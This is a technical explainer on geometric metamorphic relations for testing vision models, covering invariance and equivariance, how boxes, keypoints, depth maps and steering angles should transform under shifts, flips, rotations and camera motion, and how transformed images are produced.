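# Geometric metamorphic relations for testing vision and perception models

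## What is a geometric metamorphic relation?

A geometric metamorphic relation is a rule for testing software that interprets images. It specifies how the output must change, if at all, when the input undergoes a geometric change such as a shift, a rotation or a camera movement. For example, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after it is shifted ten pixels to the right, so a program that names the main object in a picture should give the same name for both versions. A tester can check this without knowing what the picture shows, because the check only compares the program's two outputs.

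The programs being tested are mostly deep neural networks, which consist of many layers of adjustable numbers that training fits to example data. An image classifier returns one label for a whole picture. An object detector returns a label and a rectangular box for each object it finds. Other models estimate the pose of a body or the distance to every visible surface, steer a car or a robot arm, or answer questions about an image in words. Geometric relations exist for all of these models, but the part of the output that must stay fixed depends on the kind of model.

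### The oracle problem

Testing requires a way to decide whether an output is correct, which software engineers call an oracle. The oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing the correct output for a given test input. Liu, Kuo and colleagues use the term both when no oracle exists and when one exists but takes too many resources to use.

For a vision model, the usual oracle is a person who labels each test picture or draws a box on it. This works for a fixed collection of annotated pictures, but after deployment the model receives unlabelled images, often from cameras, places and weather that the collection did not include. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) warn in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, that test data usually fail to represent future data fully. They also consider the oracle problem especially severe for learned systems, since people build such systems to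 answer questions with no known answer. People cannot label some outputs by hand at all, such as the distance in metres to the surface behind each pixel of a street scene.

### How a metamorphic test works

The sine function is the usual example of a metamorphic relation. Suppose a program returns 0.4695 for the sine of 28°. Few people can tell whether that is right, but the sine repeats every 360°, so the program must return the same value for 388°. Chen, Poon and colleagues (2021), in *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks*, use this pair to define the terms. 28° is the source input, 388° is the follow-up input, and the rule sin(x) = sin(x + 360°) is the metamorphic relation. If the two outputs differ by more than rounding explains, the tester knows the program is faulty, even without knowing the true sine of either angle.

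With a photograph of a dog and an image classifier, the test runs as follows:

1. The tester states the relation: a shift of ten pixels to the right must leave the label unchanged.
2. The tester picks a source input, which can be any suitable photograph, labelled or not.
3. A short routine moves every pixel ten places to the right and so produces the follow-up input.
4. The classifier processes both pictures and returns two outputs.
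5. The tester compares them. "Dog" and "dog" satisfy the relation, while "dog" and "fox" break it.

A pair of outputs that breaks the relation is a violation, and the violation rate is the share of tested pairs that break it. Once someone has written the relation down, a computer can create the transformed inputs and check the outputs. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* that if the source inputs are also generated automatically, no human is needed to produce inputs or check outputs.

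Numerical outputs rarely match exactly, so the tester has to set a tolerance, the largest deviation from the expected output that still counts as a pass. Segura and colleagues credit Murphy and colleagues with an early version of this idea, a function that checks whether two outputs are close enough to count as equal. A relation may also hold only for some source inputs. Mirroring an image of a lion doesn't change its correct label, but mirroring a handwritten digit can make it invalid, so Chen and colleagues applied one mirroring relation only to 0, 1 and 8, whose shapes mirroring preserves.

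A correct model must satisfy the relation, but satisfying it does not prove that a model is correct, because a classifier that labels both pictures of the dog "fox" also passes.

### Invariance and equivariance relations

An invariance relation requires the output to stay the same when the input is transformed, while an equivariance relation requires it to change in a way the transformation determines. The sine function, an example used in *HOMRS* (Tambon, Antoniol and Khomh, 2021), has both kinds of relation. Adding 360° to the angle leaves the value unchanged, and adding 180° reverses its sign. A program that returns 0.4695 for 28° must therefore return −0.4695 for 208°.

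In symbols, let f be the model, x the source input and T the transformation, so that T(x) is the follow-up input. An invariance relation then reads

f(T(x)) = f(x)

and an equivariance relation reads

f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)),

where T′ is the change that T brings about in the output. Just and Schweiggert (2011), in *Automating Unit and Integration Testing with Partial Oracles*, give a more general form that covers both. They describe a metamorphic relation as a pair, one rule for the inputs and one for the outputs, such that whenever the inputs satisfy the first rule, the inputs and outputs together must satisfy the second.

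An object detector must satisfy both invariance and equivariance relations. Suppose it finds a dog in a box that spans 120 to 260 pixels from the left edge of the image and 80 to 210 pixels from the top. The tester then shifts the image ten pixels to the right. The class must still be "dog", which is an invariance relation. The box must now span 130 to 270 pixels from the left, with its top and bottom edges unchanged, which is an equivariance relation.

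A loose tolerance can hide a failure. Testers often compare boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap area of two boxes divided by the area they cover together. If the detector in this example failed to move its box, the old box and the expected one would still have an IoU of 130/150, or about 0.87, so a tester who accepted any IoU above 0.5 would record a pass.

A model that ignores its input and always returns the same answer satisfies every invariance relation, but equivariance relations catch this failure. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* describes the counterpart in text. Its tests combine edits to a problem that must not change the answer with edits that must normally change it, because the first kind alone would miss a model that overlooks a changed condition and repeats a memorized result.

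The rule for the output can be less obvious than it is for the shifted box. TopoToolbox, a software package for analysing terrain, has a test that rotates an elevation map by 90° and computes the steepness at every point. Rotating first and computing afterwards gives the same map as computing first and rotating afterwards, apart from tiny differences caused by the order of the arithmetic. The same test fails for the slope in the x direction alone, even though the software is correct, because a quarter turn exchanges the x and y directions. Rotating the output is therefore the wrong rule for that quantity. Whoever writes an equivariance relation has to work out T′ for the particular output under test.

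### Origin and spread of the method

Programmers checked identities between outputs before metamorphic testing had a name. Segura and colleagues mention earlier work that tested numerical programs by checking whether P(x) = P(x₁) + P(x₂) for random values, and work on fault tolerance that ran a program on the same input expressed in different ways. The name comes from *Metamorphic Testing*, a 1998 technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. They noted that testers learn from the tests a program fails and usually discard the ones it passes. They proposed building new tests from the passed ones, and called the approach metamorphic because the new test cases evolve from the old.

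Their report contains no images, but its last example has both an invariance and an equivariance relation. The program under test solves a system of linear equations. Reordering the equations must leave the solution unchanged (invariance), and swapping two columns of coefficients must swap the corresponding entries of the solution (equivariance). The authors then gave one variable in the program a wrong starting value. For a system of three equations, the faulty program returned the correct solution, (0, 0, 1/3), so substituting it into the equations would not have revealed the fault. When the second and third equations were swapped, the program reported that no solution existed.

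Image-processing programs were among the early applications. *Towards Automatic Testing of Imaging Software* (2007) reports that testers at the time inspected results by eye or used well-known test pictures whose correct output they could specify in advance. Mayer and Guderlei (2006), in *On Random Testing of Image Processing Applications*, instead generated random pictures and used metamorphic relations, among other criteria, to judge the output of a distance transform, which computes distances between pixels. Just and Schweiggert tested part of an encoder for the JPEG 2000 picture format with relations that were in effect geometric. Swapping the picture's rows with its columns had to do the same to the output, and adding a strip of zeros to the picture's leading side had to shift the output.

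Researchers usually judged such relations by planting small faults in a program and counting how many the relations exposed. *Measuring Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations for Image Processing Using Mutation Testing* cites a study in which metamorphic testing detected up to 90% of the faulty versions of an edge-detection program. These programs followed an exact mathematical definition, so their relations were theorems about the correct output.

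Machine learning weakened that guarantee. Segura and colleagues report that Xie and colleagues tested two simple classification algorithms and separated the properties an algorithm must have by definition from those its users merely expect. Most geometric relations for vision models are expectations, because ordinary training does not guarantee that a network will treat a shifted image of a dog like the original. This affects what a violation proves.

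The method spread to deep networks from about 2017, as research on testing learned systems grew. Zhang and colleagues counted papers on such testing from 2007 to June 2019 and found that 85% had appeared since 2016. Two early tools, DeepTest and DeepRoad (both 2018), tested networks for autonomous cars. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) applied metamorphic relations to freely available networks for image classification and object detection, without looking inside them. *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) called metamorphic testing a mainstream answer to the oracle problem.

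### Three uses of the same transformations

Engineers shift and rotate pictures for several purposes, and the results are easy to confuse.

One purpose is training, where developers add transformed copies of labelled pictures to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. This changes the model but does not by itself test it. In a 2021 experiment, Chen and colleagues trained two versions of LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, on equal numbers of handwritten digits, with transformed copies making up between 3% and 25% of the second version's training pictures. The second version classified new digits more accurately for each of five transformations, including rotation, shifting and rescaling, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. The comparisons used different training-set sizes and different shares of transformed pictures, so they cannot show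 which transformation helps most.

An experimenter can also measure robustness by transforming labelled test pictures and seeing how far accuracy falls. This method needs labels, but it also rests on a metamorphic relation, because the experimenter assumes that the label "dog" remains correct after a picture of a dog is shifted.

Metamorphic testing compares the two outputs and needs no labels. It produces a violation rate or, for invariance relations, the complement of that rate, called consistency. Consistency is the share of inputs whose prediction does not change under a transformation. Neither figure can be used as a measure of lost accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly, but only 850 after a shift, so accuracy falls by five percentage points. If the only changes were correct answers that became wrong, 50 labels changed. If all 100 wrong answers became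 right and 150 right ones became wrong, 250 labels changed. The violation rate could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 25%.

*From Principles to Practice* tested TSViT, a network for satellite images, on 5,000 altered input pairs for each of four relations. The network scored well against labels but violated one relation, which concerned a vegetation index, in 47.2% of cases. This shows that a model can have a good label-based score and still violate a relation often. None of the four relations was a shift or a rotation, so the figure does not measure how the network handles geometric changes.

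The evidence in the following sections comes from label-based measurement and metamorphic testing, with the method given for each result.

### Moving the picture and moving the camera

Geometric metamorphic relations for images concern position. Many other metamorphic relations don't involve geometry. Tambon and colleagues give the example of a mug that remains a mug when someone blurs the picture or changes its contrast. Geometric relations can be grouped by what moves.

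An image-plane transformation, such as a shift, rotation, rescaling, shear or flip, moves the pixels of an existing image. It may push parts of the scene out of the frame, but it doesn't reveal anything that was hidden in the original image. A computer can produce the follow-up input from the source input alone.

A viewpoint change moves or turns the camera in the three-dimensional scene. If a camera on a street moves a step to the left, a nearby lamp post shifts against the houses behind it, the side of a parked car comes into view, and a doorway disappears behind the car. Rearranging the pixels of a photograph taken before the move generally cannot produce the one taken after it, because the first photograph does not show the surfaces that were hidden. The tester needs another photograph, a simulator or a three-dimensional model of the scene.

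The expected output is also harder to state when the camera moves. Shifting the image by ten pixels must move every box by ten pixels, but when the camera moves sideways, the box around the lamp post must move much further than the boxes around the houses. The tester can predict each movement only if they know how far away the object is.

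## What output should follow when an image or a camera is moved?

To write a geometric test, the tester has to work out what a correct model would return for the transformed input. For a shifted picture, this takes a few additions. For a tilted box or a moved camera, the output for the source input often contains too little information to work this out, so the tester has to get the rest elsewhere or accept an approximate relation.

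### The general relation

Invariance and equivariance relations share the form

f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)),

where f is the model, x the source input, T the transformation and T′ the matching change in the output.

T and T′ are usually different operations. To shift a picture ten pixels to the right, T moves every pixel value, while T′ for a box only adds ten to the x-coordinates of its left and right edges. Each setting of T has its own T′, so *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) indexes both by the particular movement. If T′ changes nothing, the relation is an invariance relation. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) also treats invariance as this special case, though it studies networks' internal representations as well as their final outputs.

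Papers differ in how they use "equivariance". *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023) first uses it only for cases where the input and output transform in the same way, and calls the remaining cases "covariance". It then uses "equivariance" for both.

The tester can find T′ by considering what a perfect model would output. If y(x) is the correct output for x, then T′ must satisfy y(T(x)) = T′(y(x)) for every source input x in the test. No T′ can do this if two source inputs have the same correct output before the transformation but different correct outputs after it.

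If a model satisfies the relations for T₁ and T₂, it also satisfies the relation for T₁ followed by T₂, and the expected output is the original output with T₁′ and then T₂′ applied. Testers can use this to check their choice of T′ before running any model. For example, flipping an image twice restores it, so applying the T′ for a flip twice must restore the output.

### Where each pixel goes

Let x be a point's distance in pixels from the left edge of the picture, y its distance from the top edge, and W the picture's width. Each of the basic transformations multiplies the column (x, y, 1) by a 3×3 matrix. The 1 lets the matrix shift the point by adding constants to x and y.

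| Transformation | New position of the point (x, y) | Rows of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by a to the right and b down | (x + a, y + b) | (1, 0, a), (0, 1, b), (0, 0, 1) |
| Rotation by θ about the top left corner | (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ) | (cos θ, −sin θ, 0), (sin θ, cos θ, 0), (0, 0, 1) |
| Scaling by s | (sx, sy) | (s, 0, 0), (0, s, 0), (0, 0, 1) |
| Horizontal shear by k | (x + ky, y) | (1, k, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) |
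| Left-right flip | (W − x, y) | (−1, 0, W), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) |

Because y increases downwards, a positive θ turns the picture clockwise. Testers usually want to rotate about the centre (c, d) of the picture. They can shift the centre to the corner, rotate and shift back, which gives

x′ = c + (x − c) cos θ − (y − d) sin θ
y′ = d + (x − c) sin θ + (y − d) cos θ.

The flip formula applies to positions measured as distances. If a program instead numbers its pixel columns from 0, column j moves to column W − 1 − j, and using W − j shifts every expected position by one pixel.

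All five are affine transformations, so their matrices end in the row (0, 0, 1). A homography may have any last row (g, h, i). The multiplication then produces a third coordinate that differs from 1, and the program divides by it:

x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + i), y′ = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + i),

where the letters a to i stand for the nine entries of the matrix. Szeliski (2004), in *Image Alignment and Stitching*, arranges these transformations by what they preserve. A rotation with a shift keeps lengths, adding a uniform scaling keeps only angles, a general affine transformation keeps parallel lines parallel, and a homography keeps only straight lines straight.

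### Labels, boxes and masks

A class label normally stays the same, so T′ changes nothing. This holds only if the class does not depend on position or orientation. A handwritten 6 turned by 180° becomes a 9, so the correct T′ swaps the labels 6 and 9. A 4 turned upside down is not a digit, so the tester has to leave it out.

An upright box is defined by the positions of its left and right edges, x₁ and x₂, and its top and bottom edges, y₁ and y₂. The dog from the earlier example has a box that runs from 120 to 260 horizontally and from 80 to 210 vertically, in a picture 640 pixels wide and 480 high.

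- A shift adds the offset to the edges.
- Scaling by one half gives a box from 60 to 130 and from 40 to 105.
- A left-right flip sends x₁ to 640 − x₁, which is now the right edge. The new box runs from 640 − 260 = 380 to 640 − 120 = 520, with the same top and bottom.
- A clockwise quarter turn sends (x, y) to (480 − y, x), so the box runs from 270 to 400 horizontally and from 120 to 260 vertically.

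In each case the four old numbers determine the four new ones.

A segmentation mask assigns a class to every pixel. For a mask, T′ moves the pixels the same way T moves the picture, so the pixel at T(p) must have the class that p had before. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) calls this case "same-equivariance". Some models also number the individual objects. A correct model may number them differently in the second picture, so the tester has to match the objects before comparing them.

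When an output contains directions, those directions have to be transformed along with the pixel positions. Optical flow, for example, assigns each pixel an arrow for its movement between two video frames. The NERO paper points out that when both frames are rotated, the arrows have to move to their new pixels and turn by the same angle. When both frames are flipped left to right, the arrows' horizontal components change sign, and when both are scaled by s, the arrows' lengths are multiplied by s.

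### A rotated box

Quarter turns and half turns give exact rules for upright boxes. Other angles do not. Suppose a detector returns a box 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and the tester rotates the picture by 10° about the centre of the box. The simplest rule rotates the four corners and draws an upright box around them. That box has

width = 100 cos 10° + 40 sin 10° ≈ 105 pixels
height = 100 sin 10° + 40 cos 10° ≈ 57 pixels.

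It certainly contains the object, but it fits tightly only if the object reaches into the corners of the original box. Suppose the object is an ellipse that fills the box. A rotated ellipse with half-axes of 50 and 20 pixels has a tight upright box with

width = 2 √(50² cos² 10° + 20² sin² 10°) ≈ 99 pixels
height = 2 √(50² sin² 10° + 20² cos² 10°) ≈ 43 pixels.

This smaller box lies inside the expected one, so their IoU is the ratio of their areas, about 4,250/5,984 or 0.71. A perfect detector returns the smaller box, so if the tester requires an IoU of at least 0.75, the test records a violation even though the detector made no error. At 5° the IoU would be about 0.81 and the same detector would pass.

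The original box does not determine the new one, so no formula that works from the box alone can remove the problem. For example, two thin sticks that lie along opposite diagonals of the 100 by 40 box both have that same box. After the 10° rotation, the stick that has turned towards the horizontal has a box of about 105 by 22 pixels, and the other has one of about 92 by 57. The enclosing rule also fails the round-trip check. Rotating the picture by 10° and then back restores it, but applying the rule twice turns the 100 by 40 box into one of about 114 by 74.

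Developers face the same difficulty when they add rotated pictures to training data, since each copy needs a new box. In *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection*, Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues (2021) found that most of the software they examined used the enclosing box, and they compared it with alternatives. They generated random shapes that touch all four sides of a box. They then searched for the single shape whose box, after rotation, overlaps best on average with the true boxes of the rotated random shapes, and the search converged on the ellipse.

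They then trained the detector RetinaNet with each rule and tested it on rotated pictures from COCO, a standard image collection, using object outlines to obtain the true boxes. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when detections are complete, correct and well placed. At test rotations of about 10°, RetinaNet scored 28.4 after training with enclosing boxes and 36.8 with the ellipse rule. This 2021 result concerns training, but it indicates that enclosing boxes are inaccurate enough to matter on ordinary photographs.

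A tester can use the ellipse rule, but the resulting box is still a guess. In the study by Kalra and colleagues, ellipse boxes had an average IoU of only about 0.73 with the true boxes of random shapes. It is better to get more information about the object, such as a segmentation mask. The tester can then rotate the mask's outline and draw a tight box around it.

Some detectors return tilted boxes, described by a centre, width, height and angle. For these, T′ rotates the centre, adds θ to the angle and keeps the width and height unchanged. The difference between tilted and upright boxes matters to users who measure objects from them. *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) measures litter in rivers from upright boxes. These tend to make a tilted bottle appear too short and too thick, so the evaluation covered only horizontal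 and vertical objects.

Shear causes the same ambiguity as rotation, since it also turns the box into a tilted shape whose corners may be empty.

### Flips exchange left and right

A pose estimator returns keypoints, which are named positions such as "nose" or "left wrist". For a shift, scaling or rotation, T′ applies the same formula to every point. For a flip, T′ must also swap "left" and "right" in the names, so "left wrist" becomes "right wrist".

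Take a person who faces the camera in a picture 640 pixels wide, with the left wrist at (420, 310) and the right wrist at (200, 300). The flip moves these image points to (220, 310) and (440, 300). The mirrored picture shows another person facing the camera, and that person's left wrist is the one at (440, 300). T′ must therefore mirror the positions and exchange the names of all paired points:

new left wrist = mirrored old right wrist
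new right wrist = mirrored old left wrist.

Unpaired points such as the nose keep their names. If the tester forgets to swap the left and right names of paired points, the expected position of the left wrist is 220 pixels from the correct one, and every accurate pose estimator appears to fail. Masks that distinguish the left lung from the right need the same swap, as do road-sign labels such as "left turn" and "right turn".

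A steering model returns an angle. If positive angles mean right and zero means straight ahead, a mirrored right-hand bend requires the opposite angle:

f(flip(x)) = −f(x).

A steering model that returns 5° for a picture should return −5° for its mirror image. Testers can use this relation to detect a constant bias without any recorded steering angle. If the model always steers 2° too far to the right, it returns 7° and −3°, which add up to 4°, twice the bias, instead of zero.

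The relation holds when the camera is on the car's centre line and left and right are interchangeable on the road. A mirrored picture of right-hand traffic shows left-hand traffic and reversed lettering, and at a junction the correct action may not be the reverse of the original one.

A horizontal shift is harder to handle. Moving the picture to the right resembles turning the car slightly to the left, so the model should steer further right. How much further depends on the car's speed and how sharply it should return to its course, which the picture doesn't show. The tester can still require a direction of change, f(T(x)) ≥ f(x), which fits the general form of Just and Schweiggert but gives no exact T′.

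### Size, distance and depth maps

For the remaining outputs, the tester needs a model of the camera. The usual choice is the pinhole camera, in which light travels in straight lines through a single point, the optical centre. Let a surface point lie X metres to the right of the camera's axis, Y metres below it and Z metres in front. If (u, v) is its position in pixels relative to the centre of the picture, then

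u = fX/Z and v = fY/Z.

In these camera formulas, f now stands for the focal length in pixels, not the model. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 1 metre wide and 1 metre away appears 1,000 pixels wide.

The relation between size and distance follows at once. If two ends of an object lie at the same depth Z and S metres apart, their images lie

s = fS/Z

pixels apart. Projected size is therefore inversely proportional to distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres high covers 75 pixels at 20 metres and 150 pixels at 10 metres. Its area in the picture quadruples when the distance halves. The formula is accurate for objects that are shallow compared with their distance, because the near and far ends of a long object have different depths.

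A depth map gives the distance to the surface behind each pixel. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), a survey, distinguishes metric depth, in units such as metres, from relative depth, which is correct only up to an unknown scale factor and sometimes an added constant. For a flip, or a rotation about the centre, the expected depth map is the old one with its values moved to their new pixels. Before comparing relative depth maps, the tester has to fit the scale, and the constant if there is one, because two correct outputs may differ in them.

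Resizing contains a trap. Suppose the tester doubles the width and height of a picture. Every object now covers twice as many pixels, so it looks like an object at half the distance. But the camera and the scene have not moved. What has changed is the focal length in pixels, which has doubled along with everything else in the picture. In Z = fS/s, both f and s double, and Z stays the same. The correct relation is

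D′(2x, 2y) = D(x, y),

where D and D′ are the two depth maps, provided that the model receives the new focal length or can work it out.

The image alone does not determine which reading is right. Multiplying f and Z by the same number leaves the position fX/Z unchanged, as *Adapting Monocular Depth Estimation in Novel Scenes through Disparity Refinement* (2026) shows. *Learning Depth from Single Images with Deep Neural Network Embedding Focal Length* (2018) illustrates the ambiguity with photographs taken at focal lengths of 105 and 50 millimetres. A flat object looks as large from 2.1 metres away at 105 millimetres as it does from 1 metre away at 50 millimetres.

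Current depth models handle the focal length in several ways, so testers have to know which kind they are testing. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanisms in 11 recent models. Metric3D v2 multiplies its network's output by the focal length, so an error in the focal length causes an equal relative error in every depth. If a tester doubles the picture's size but keeps the old focal length, even a correct network output gives depths half as large as they should be, so the test itself causes the violation. Depth Pro uses the ratio of picture width to focal length. Resizing the whole picture leaves that ratio unchanged, but doubling its size and cropping it back to the old width halves the ratio.

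Some models can also estimate the focal length from the picture. The same study used labelled data to measure how much depth accuracy depends on that estimate. It counted a picture as a failure when fewer than half of its pixels had a predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. On 652 street pictures from the KITTI collection, Depth Pro failed on 62.1% when it had to estimate the focal length and on 6.6% when it received the true one. For MoGe-2, the figures were 35.0% and 0.6%. The gap was smaller for MetricAnything-PointMap, which failed on 3.8% and 0.0% of the same pictures, and for Depth Pro on indoor pictures from NYUv2, where its failure rate fell only from 3.5% to 2.6%. For models with a large gap, a resizing test that doesn't supply the focal length mostly measures how well the model estimates it.

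### A camera that only turns

If the camera rotates about its optical centre, the tester can compute the new position of every visible point without knowing any distances. The calculation uses a matrix K with rows (f, 0, c), (0, f, d) and (0, 0, 1), where (c, d) is the centre of the picture, and a matrix R that converts directions from the old camera axes to the new ones.

1. Write the pixel as p = (x, y, 1). Multiplying by K⁻¹ gives the direction of the line of sight through that pixel, ((x − c)/f, (y − d)/f, 1). A surface at depth Z lies at Z times this direction.
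2. Multiplying by R expresses the surface point in the new camera's axes, which gives Z R K⁻¹ p.
3. Multiplying by K projects it into the new picture, which gives Z K R K⁻¹ p.
4. Dividing by the third coordinate produces the pixel position. Z is a factor of all three coordinates, so the division removes it.

The new position is therefore K R K⁻¹ p, up to that division, and H = K R K⁻¹ is a homography. MIT CSAIL's *Manual panorama stitching from multiple views* explains that all points along one line of sight land on the same new pixel, however far away they are. This is why software can stitch a panorama from photographs taken by a turning camera.

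For a turn to the left by θ, a point u pixels to the right of the picture's centre and v below it moves to

u′ = f (u cos θ + f sin θ) / (f cos θ − u sin θ)
v′ = f v / (f cos θ − u sin θ).

If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels turns by 5°, the point at the centre (u = 0) moves to u = 1,000 tan 5°, about 87 pixels to the right. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide, a point on the left edge moves about 117 pixels, and a point on the right edge moves about 131 pixels and leaves the picture. A tester who imitated the turn by shifting the whole picture 87 pixels would misplace a point 500 pixels right of the centre by 27 pixels.

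Rotating and scaling an image are special cases of H. If the camera rolls about its optical axis, H is a rotation about the centre of the picture. If the camera does not turn but its lens zooms in, the two pictures have different matrices K, and H is a scaling about the centre. Shifting the picture only approximates a small turn of the camera, and no movement of an ordinary camera produces a flip.

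The turn leaves a class label unchanged as long as the object remains in view, and it moves keypoints and masks by H. Upright boxes suffer from the same ambiguity as under rotation, to a degree that depends on the turn. Depth maps need extra care because their values can change as well as their positions. Many models report Z, the distance measured along the camera's axis, and the axis has turned. The new value is

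Z′ = Z (cos θ − (u/f) sin θ).

For a surface on the left edge of the picture, a depth of 20 metres becomes about 21 metres after the 5° turn. If the depth map instead stores the distance along each line of sight, the values stay the same.

Real cameras rarely turn exactly about their optical centres. If a camera sits 1.5 metres in front of the point about which a robot turns, a 5° turn also moves the camera about 0.13 metres sideways. This movement shifts an object 5 metres away by about a further 26 pixels in the image.

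### A camera that changes position

When the camera moves b metres to the right and keeps its direction, every surface point has the same Z as before but lies b metres further to the left, relative to the camera. Its position in the picture becomes

u′ = f (X − b)/Z = u − fb/Z.

The depth no longer cancels, so nearer objects shift further in the image. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 0.2 metres to the right, an object 5 metres away shifts to the left by 1,000 × 0.2/5 = 40 pixels, while one 20 metres away shifts by 10. The MIT textbook chapter *Stereo Vision* uses the same equation in reverse to calculate an object's depth from the difference in its position between two cameras' pictures.

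So the tester needs to know an object's depth, as well as its box, to predict how far the box will shift. Two objects can have identical boxes in the first picture and different ones in the second if one is small and near and the other is large and far away. Szeliski notes that a program could compute every new position if it knew the depth of each pixel, but that ordinary photographs do not record depth. The tester has to get it from a simulator, a laser scanner or a second camera, and any error in it carries over to the expected output. If an object is 5 metres away but the tester's depth value is 5.5 metres, the expected shift is 36 pixels instead of 40.

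Even one depth per object is sometimes not enough. If a car extends from 5 to 9 metres from the camera, its near end shifts by 40 pixels and its far end by 22, so its box changes width as well as position.

The move also reveals some surfaces and hides others. If a person stands 5 metres away in front of a wall 20 metres away, the person shifts 40 pixels to the left and the wall 10. A strip of wall 30 pixels wide comes into view to the right of the person, and a strip of the same width disappears on the left. At 20 metres, 30 pixels correspond to 0.6 metres, enough to reveal another person. A detector that reports one more object in the second picture may be right, so the tester can compare only the objects that both pictures show.

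When the camera moves forward m metres, every depth falls from Z to Z − m, so an object's size in the picture and its distance from the picture's centre both grow by the factor Z/(Z − m). After a move of 2 metres, an object that was 20 metres away looks about 1.11 times as large, and one that was 5 metres away looks about 1.67 times as large. Rescaling the picture enlarges both objects by the same factor, so it cannot represent an approach through a scene with objects at several distances.

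Flat scenes are an exception. MIT's *Homographies* proves that a homography relates any two views of a plane, even if the camera has changed position. To see why, describe the plane by a direction n at right angles to it and its distance h from the camera, so that every point P on it satisfies nᵀP = h. A camera movement sends P to RP + t, where t describes the change of position. Since nᵀP/h equals 1 on the plane, this is the same as (R + t nᵀ/h) P, and the homography is

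H = K (R + t nᵀ/h) K⁻¹.

The tester needs only the plane's direction and distance, instead of a depth for every pixel. The formula works for a sheet of paper, a building's facade or the markings on a level road, but it gives wrong positions for anything that stands out from the surface.

### Relations by transformation and task

The table uses the symbols introduced above. All rows assume that the object remains in the picture and stays recognisable.

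| Transformation | Task | Expected output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, rotation, scaling or shear | Class label | Same label | The class does not depend on orientation |
| Shift, rotation, scaling or shear | Keypoints, mask | Positions move by the same formula as the pixels | The comparison covers only parts visible in both pictures |
| Shift or scaling | Upright box | Edges move by the same formula | None beyond the general assumption |
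| Quarter or half turn | Upright box | Edges rotate and exchange roles | The tester uses the new picture's width and height |
| Rotation by another angle, or shear | Upright box | Tight box around the transformed outline | The tester knows the outline; otherwise the box is approximate |
| Left-right flip | Upright box | From W − x₂ to W − x₁, same top and bottom | None beyond the general assumption |
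| Left-right flip | Keypoints | Mirrored positions, with left and right names exchanged | Unpaired points keep their names |
| Left-right flip | Steering angle | Opposite sign | Zero means straight ahead, and the road has no left-right rule that affects the action |
| Resizing | Metric depth | Same values at the new positions | The model receives or correctly estimates the new focal length |
| Resizing | Relative depth | Same values up to scale, and a constant where the model allows one | The tester fits these before comparing |
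| Camera turn | Keypoints, mask | Positions move by K R K⁻¹ | The optical centre stays fixed and the tester knows the focal length |
| Camera turn to the left | Depth along the axis | Z (cos θ − (u/f) sin θ) at the new position | As for keypoints |
| Sideways camera move to the right | Keypoints | Shift of fb/Z to the left | The tester knows each point's depth, and both pictures show the point |
| Forward camera move | Size of a box | Multiplied by Z/(Z − m) | The tester knows the depth, and the object is shallow compared with it |
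| Any camera move, flat scene | Keypoints, mask | Positions move by K (R + t nᵀ/h) K⁻¹ | All compared points lie on one plane of known direction and distance |

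## How are the transformed inputs made?

A follow-up input should differ from its source only by the change the relation specifies. In practice, every method of making one also changes something else, such as the image's sharpness, border or shadows. A model may react to that side effect instead of the geometric change, so testers need to know which artefacts their method adds.

### Warping a picture

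Programs that shift, rotate or rescale a picture usually work backwards. OpenCV's *Geometric Image Transformations*, part of the manual of a widely used image-processing library, gives the rule. For each pixel of the new picture, the program computes the matching position in the old picture and copies the value from there:

new(x, y) = old(T⁻¹(x, y)).

Moving each original pixel to its new position could leave holes in the transformed picture. For example, a program that doubled a picture's width by sending column j to column 2j would fill columns 0, 2 and 4 but leave columns 1 and 3 empty.

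The point in the original image that corresponds to an output pixel often falls between pixels, so the program has to interpolate. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, which preserves the original values but makes slanted edges jagged. Bilinear interpolation, the default for affine and perspective warps in OpenCV, takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. This gives smooth edges but blurs fine detail. Segmentation masks need nearest-neighbour interpolation because their values are class numbers. If 1 stands for road and 3 for car, their average is 2, which might stand for a pedestrian.

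A single row of pixels can show the main effects. Suppose part of a scene has the brightness values 40, 10, 20, 90, 20, 60 and 70, and the picture covers only the middle five. The table shows the picture after several kinds of shift to the right.

| Version | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Source picture | 10, 20, 90, 20, 60 |
| Half-pixel shift, bilinear interpolation | 25, 15, 55, 55, 40 |
| One-pixel shift, gap filled with black | 0, 10, 20, 90, 20 |
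| One-pixel shift, last pixel wrapped round | 60, 10, 20, 90, 20 |
| One-pixel shift, new crop of the scene | 40, 10, 20, 90, 20 |

After the half-pixel shift, each value is the average of two neighbours, so the bright pixel of 90 becomes two pixels of 55. In a two-dimensional image, a half-pixel shift both right and down spreads each pixel over four. A second half-pixel shift completes a whole-pixel move, but the peak is still 55 instead of 90. A tester combining several transformations should therefore multiply their matrices first and interpolate only once.

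Whole-pixel shifts need no interpolation, but as Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) point out in *Alias-Free Convnets*, a camera moving continuously past a scene rarely shifts the image by an exact number of pixels. For fractional shifts, they treated the pixels as samples of a smooth curve with no detail too fine for the pixel grid. To shift by m/n of a pixel, the program samples this curve at n times the resolution, moves the result by m pixels and returns it to the original resolution. This is more exact than bilinear averaging and avoids its blur, but the calculation assumes that the picture repeats at its edges.

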